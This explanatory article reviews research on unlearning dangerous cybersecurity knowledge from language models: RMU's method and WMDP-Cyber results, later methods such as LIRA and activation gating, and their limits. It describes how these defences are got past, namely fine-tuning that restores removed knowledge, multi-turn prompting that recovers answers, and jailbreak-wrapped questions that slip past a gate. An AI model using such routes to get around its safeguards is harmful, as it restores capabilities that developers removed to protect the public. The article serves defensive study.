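Developers worried about what a model knows usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals often fail because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around safety training. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning, which means removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, as a further defence. If the knowledge is gone, even a successful jailbreak gets an attacker nothing useful.

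Another option is to leave dangerous texts out of the training data. But some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and a customer could add that knowledge. A company can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, before anyone uses the model. Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation, in which the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers.

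### How RMU works

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its activations become useless on dangerous texts and stay the same on harmless ones.

The method needs two collections of text, one of which, the forget set, contains what the model should lose. For computer security, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "binary exploitation", "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration". They had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and kept only those that scored at least 9. They did not train on the WMDP questions, so a lower WMDP score has to come from losing knowledge of the subject, not from learning to fail the test.

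The retain set contains texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered texts on ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. If the two sets were similar, the model could relearn the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

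Before training, the program saves a frozen copy of the original model. It also draws a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales it to length 1. This gives a random direction, **u**, which stays fixed throughout. The program then trains the model to minimise two losses, which measure how far the model is from the desired behaviour.

The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activation on a token from the forget set and a target, *c***u**, averaged over tokens and texts. The number *c* sets how long the target is. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activation on a token from the retain set and the frozen copy's activation on the same token, averaged in the same way. The total is

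total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss,

where *α* sets how much weight the retain loss gets.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, instead of the 4,096 in Zephyr-7B. Let **u** be (0.6, 0.8), and let *c* be 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for that model. The target is then (3.9, 5.2). If the activation on a token from the forget set is (1, 2), the forget loss is

(1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 10.24 = 18.65.

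The retain loss starts at zero because the model and its frozen copy are identical. If training then moves the activation on a Wikipedia token from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), the retain loss becomes 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This is multiplied by *α*, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the shift adds 24 to the total loss, more than the forget loss. To reduce the total, training must therefore move the activations on forget texts a long way while hardly affecting those on Wikipedia.

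RMU measures both losses at one layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B, and changes the weights only in that layer and the two before it. It unlearns biology and computer security together by alternating between their forget sets.

The target's length seems to matter more than its direction. In the example, the original activation has a length of about 2.2 and the target 6.5. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have trouble processing such large activations. Their first method, CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that it worked because it made the activations larger. A random direction did just as well, so RMU uses one.

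### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models in 2024. The table gives scores before and after unlearning.

| Model (2024 results) | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU overall | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 65% → 45% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 84% → 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 80% → 58% |

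All three models' scores ended up close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, Yi-34B's score fell from about 33% to about 5%. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them lowered the WMDP-Cyber score only to 35.0%, and it also cut the overall MMLU score to 40.7%.

RMU's overall MMLU scores could hardly have shown damage to security knowledge, because only 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions cover computer security. Yi-34B's 38-point drop in that subject lowers its overall score by less than 0.3 points. Its computer security score, corrected for guessing, fell from about 79% to 28%. The computer security questions are mostly introductory ones that a student or system administrator might need to answer. Scores in college computer science held up much better. Zephyr-7B lost one point, Yi-34B lost six and Mixtral gained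 three.

The retain set probably explains much of this damage. Li and colleagues point out that Wikitext doesn't specify exactly which security knowledge RMU should keep. The problem also occurs outside security. When they used RMU to remove two law subjects from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on jurisprudence, a related subject it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

### Defenders need the same knowledge

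Researchers using a more precise method would still have to decide what counts as offensive knowledge. The search terms for the forget set included "fuzzing" (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail) and "dynamic analysis" (studying a program while it runs). Attackers and defenders both use these techniques to find flaws.

Li and colleagues accept that most security knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both attack and defence. They therefore think unlearning is better suited to biology, where some knowledge is mainly offensive. For example, they expect a model could forget the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much less useful for developing treatments. They consider WMDP-Cyber useful for measuring dangerous knowledge, but recommend the biology questions as the better guide to what to remove.

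The WMDP Benchmark proposes vetted access for defenders. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while approved security professionals would get the original under strict rules. The company providing the model would have to check applicants' identities and intentions, much as banks check new customers. Defenders at well-known firms would keep access to the original, but students and volunteers who maintain free software might find it harder to qualify. Attackers would also have a reason to try to get through the checks, since they would then have the original model.

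### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer express it. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. At every layer, they trained probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so the team concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

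The researchers also tried to jailbreak Yi-34B on one security request and one biology request, using an automated search for text that would make the model comply. The original model complied within 50 steps of the search. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours. This supports the basic case for unlearning, though two requests are a very small test.

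Unlearned knowledge can return when a model is trained further, which is called relearning. Li and colleagues applied the first version of their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. They then fine-tuned the model on the same GitHub texts that they had used as the forget set, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

The two results are compatible. A linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals, so it could miss knowledge that survives in another form. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. But the GitHub texts are full of offensive techniques, so the model may also have learned some of the material anew during fine-tuning. Giving the same training to a similar model that had never learned the subject would help separate the two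 explanations.

The explanation hardly matters to an attacker, because fine-tuning restores the score either way. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, and the texts needed are on public websites. Li and colleagues state that for such models unlearned information "can be trivially re-introduced by malicious actors". Unlearning can still stop people from using a downloaded model for attacks without further training. This may deter those who lack the skill or patience to train one, but it offers little protection against anyone else.

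Attackers who can only send prompts have fewer options, but ordinary conversation may be enough to recover some knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models the WMDP biology questions and then asked them to reconsider their answers. One of the methods they tested, NPO, trains a model to treat the forget texts as examples of bad output. After NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 24.9%, about the same as guessing. When asked to reconsider, without any hint about whether it had been right, it scored 47.8%, so the first score had badly underestimated what it still knew.

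RMU held up better, with the same model scoring 26.9% after RMU and 26.8% after reconsidering. But when told that an answer was wrong, the RMU version changed it only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting. They also found that RMU models could write much worse after a conversation had touched on the forgotten subject, which would be a serious drawback for a defender asking about a real intrusion.

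### What score to aim for

If every question tested dangerous knowledge, the ideal score after unlearning would be 25%. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asked what people use to compress files. A well-targeted unlearning method should leave a model able to answer such questions.

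Easley and Farquhar were working with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google that scored 58% before unlearning. They assumed that an ideal version would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and still get 58% of the harmless ones right:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 0.30.

So the ideal score is about 30%. It could be higher, because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model knew the answers to all 20 harmless questions, the ideal would be (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. Because the sample is small, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put the 30% estimate between about 28% and 33%.

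The same calculation gives ideal scores of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B, 28.9% for Yi-34B and 29.2% for Mixtral. RMU brought the models' actual scores to 28.2%, 29.0% and 30.8%, so the totals are close to ideal by this standard. However, a total doesn't show which questions a model still answers correctly. The large losses on MMLU's computer security questions suggest that RMU also removed plenty of harmless knowledge, and that some of the remaining correct answers on WMDP-Cyber came from guessing or from dangerous knowledge that RMU failed to remove.

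### Recognising an answer and writing one

Easley and Farquhar developed LIRA, a method that changes how a model represents a question. They train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a question is about offensive security. Then they adjust the model's middle layers until the classifier labels such questions as ordinary, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless questions. They repeat both steps.

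LIRA was compared with RMU and with gradient difference, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. The evaluation measured multiple-choice accuracy and the loss on free-response answers, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct written answer.

| Model and method | Change in WMDP-Cyber accuracy (points) | Change in free-response loss |
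|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 |

On Gemma, RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy to about 34% and LIRA lowered it to about 37%. This gap is weak evidence of which method is stronger, because Easley and Farquhar stopped training with LIRA once accuracy fell below 38%. On Llama, LIRA lowered accuracy more than RMU did.

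LIRA affected written answers much more than RMU did in both models. If the loss is an average per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, LIRA's increase of 5.4 makes each token of the correct answer about 220 times less probable on average, compared with about five times for RMU's increase of 1.7. A model unlearned with RMU may therefore still be fairly close to writing the correct answer, although Easley and Farquhar found that its output often included nonsense.

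Gradient difference shows why one measure is not enough. It made Gemma extremely unlikely to write the correct answers, but the model could still pick them out almost as well as before. Easley and Farquhar argue that multiple-choice accuracy must fall if unlearning succeeds, but that a fall does not prove success, since a model trained to always answer A would also score badly.

Neither LIRA nor RMU measurably damaged the models' performance on a retain set about general computing. That set is a better check than overall MMLU, but it was based on topics such as databases and web development, so it does not show that the models kept the security knowledge defenders need. Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that the knowledge may remain in the model in a form it cannot express.

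### Blocking knowledge while the model runs

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not change the model's weights. It sorts the texts the model should forget into topics and records the model's average activation for each topic. When a user sends a question, a small separate program compares it with these topics. If the question is similar enough to one of them, the system turns the model's activations away from that topic without changing their length. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

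On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while overall MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues present the WMDP-Cyber result as an improvement on RMU's 28.20%, but the 1.7-point difference could be due to sampling error. The ideal score for this model is also about 28%, so a lower score is not clearly better.

The method depends on detecting every question about the forgotten subject, because any question it misses goes to the original model. In a separate test on facts about fictional authors, the comparison step caught 86% of the questions it should have, and 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in common jailbreaks. All of the knowledge also remains in the weights, so the method is suitable only for companies that keep those weights private. Such a company might benefit from keeping the knowledge, because it could switch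 the block off for approved defenders without maintaining a second model.

### Attempts to prevent relearning

Some researchers are trying to make unlearned knowledge harder to restore. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a step to existing methods. The step gives differently worded versions of the same forget text similar activations, and pushes these away from the activations on retain texts. The idea is that knowledge is easier to remove cleanly when it overlaps less with what the model should keep.

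Tang and Khanna first showed that after unlearning with a method called SimNPO, only 32 steps of fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap to the original model. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. They report that their extra step made recovery harder, which is encouraging but well short of preventing it. The result is also only indirect evidence about whether a model could resist relearning cyberattack techniques.

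*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026, concentrating on methods that retrain a model's weights. It defines true forgetting as producing a model equivalent to one trained without the data to be forgotten, and finds that no method it reviewed achieves this. It also concludes that benchmarks such as WMDP are useful for showing that a model has stopped expressing knowledge, but cannot certify that the knowledge would not return under attacks such as relearning.

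Shankar and colleagues consider a defence meaningful only if the model truly forgets the hazardous knowledge. That standard seems right for a model that anyone can download, but it is probably too strict for one that attackers can reach only through prompts, because hiding the knowledge well could still make their work harder.

### The missing hands-on test

Li et al. and Easley and Farquhar tested their unlearned models with questions and written text. Neither team had the models attempt capture-the-flag tasks before and after unlearning, so their results do not show whether a model whose WMDP-Cyber score drops sharply also becomes worse at breaking into systems.

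Unlearning could reduce a model's ability to carry out attacks by less than the scores suggest, because a model with tools might look up or work out the knowledge it had lost. The effect could also be larger, because RMU distorts a model's activations whenever the model processes text like the forget set, which may include the manuals and program output it would need to read during an attack. The model might then fail even when given the right information.

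A useful experiment would need a model that can already solve many such tasks. Zephyr-7B and the other small models in these studies would probably solve few of them even before unlearning, leaving little room to measure a decline. The experiment should also include defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing a flaw, to show how much unlearning reduces the skills defenders need.
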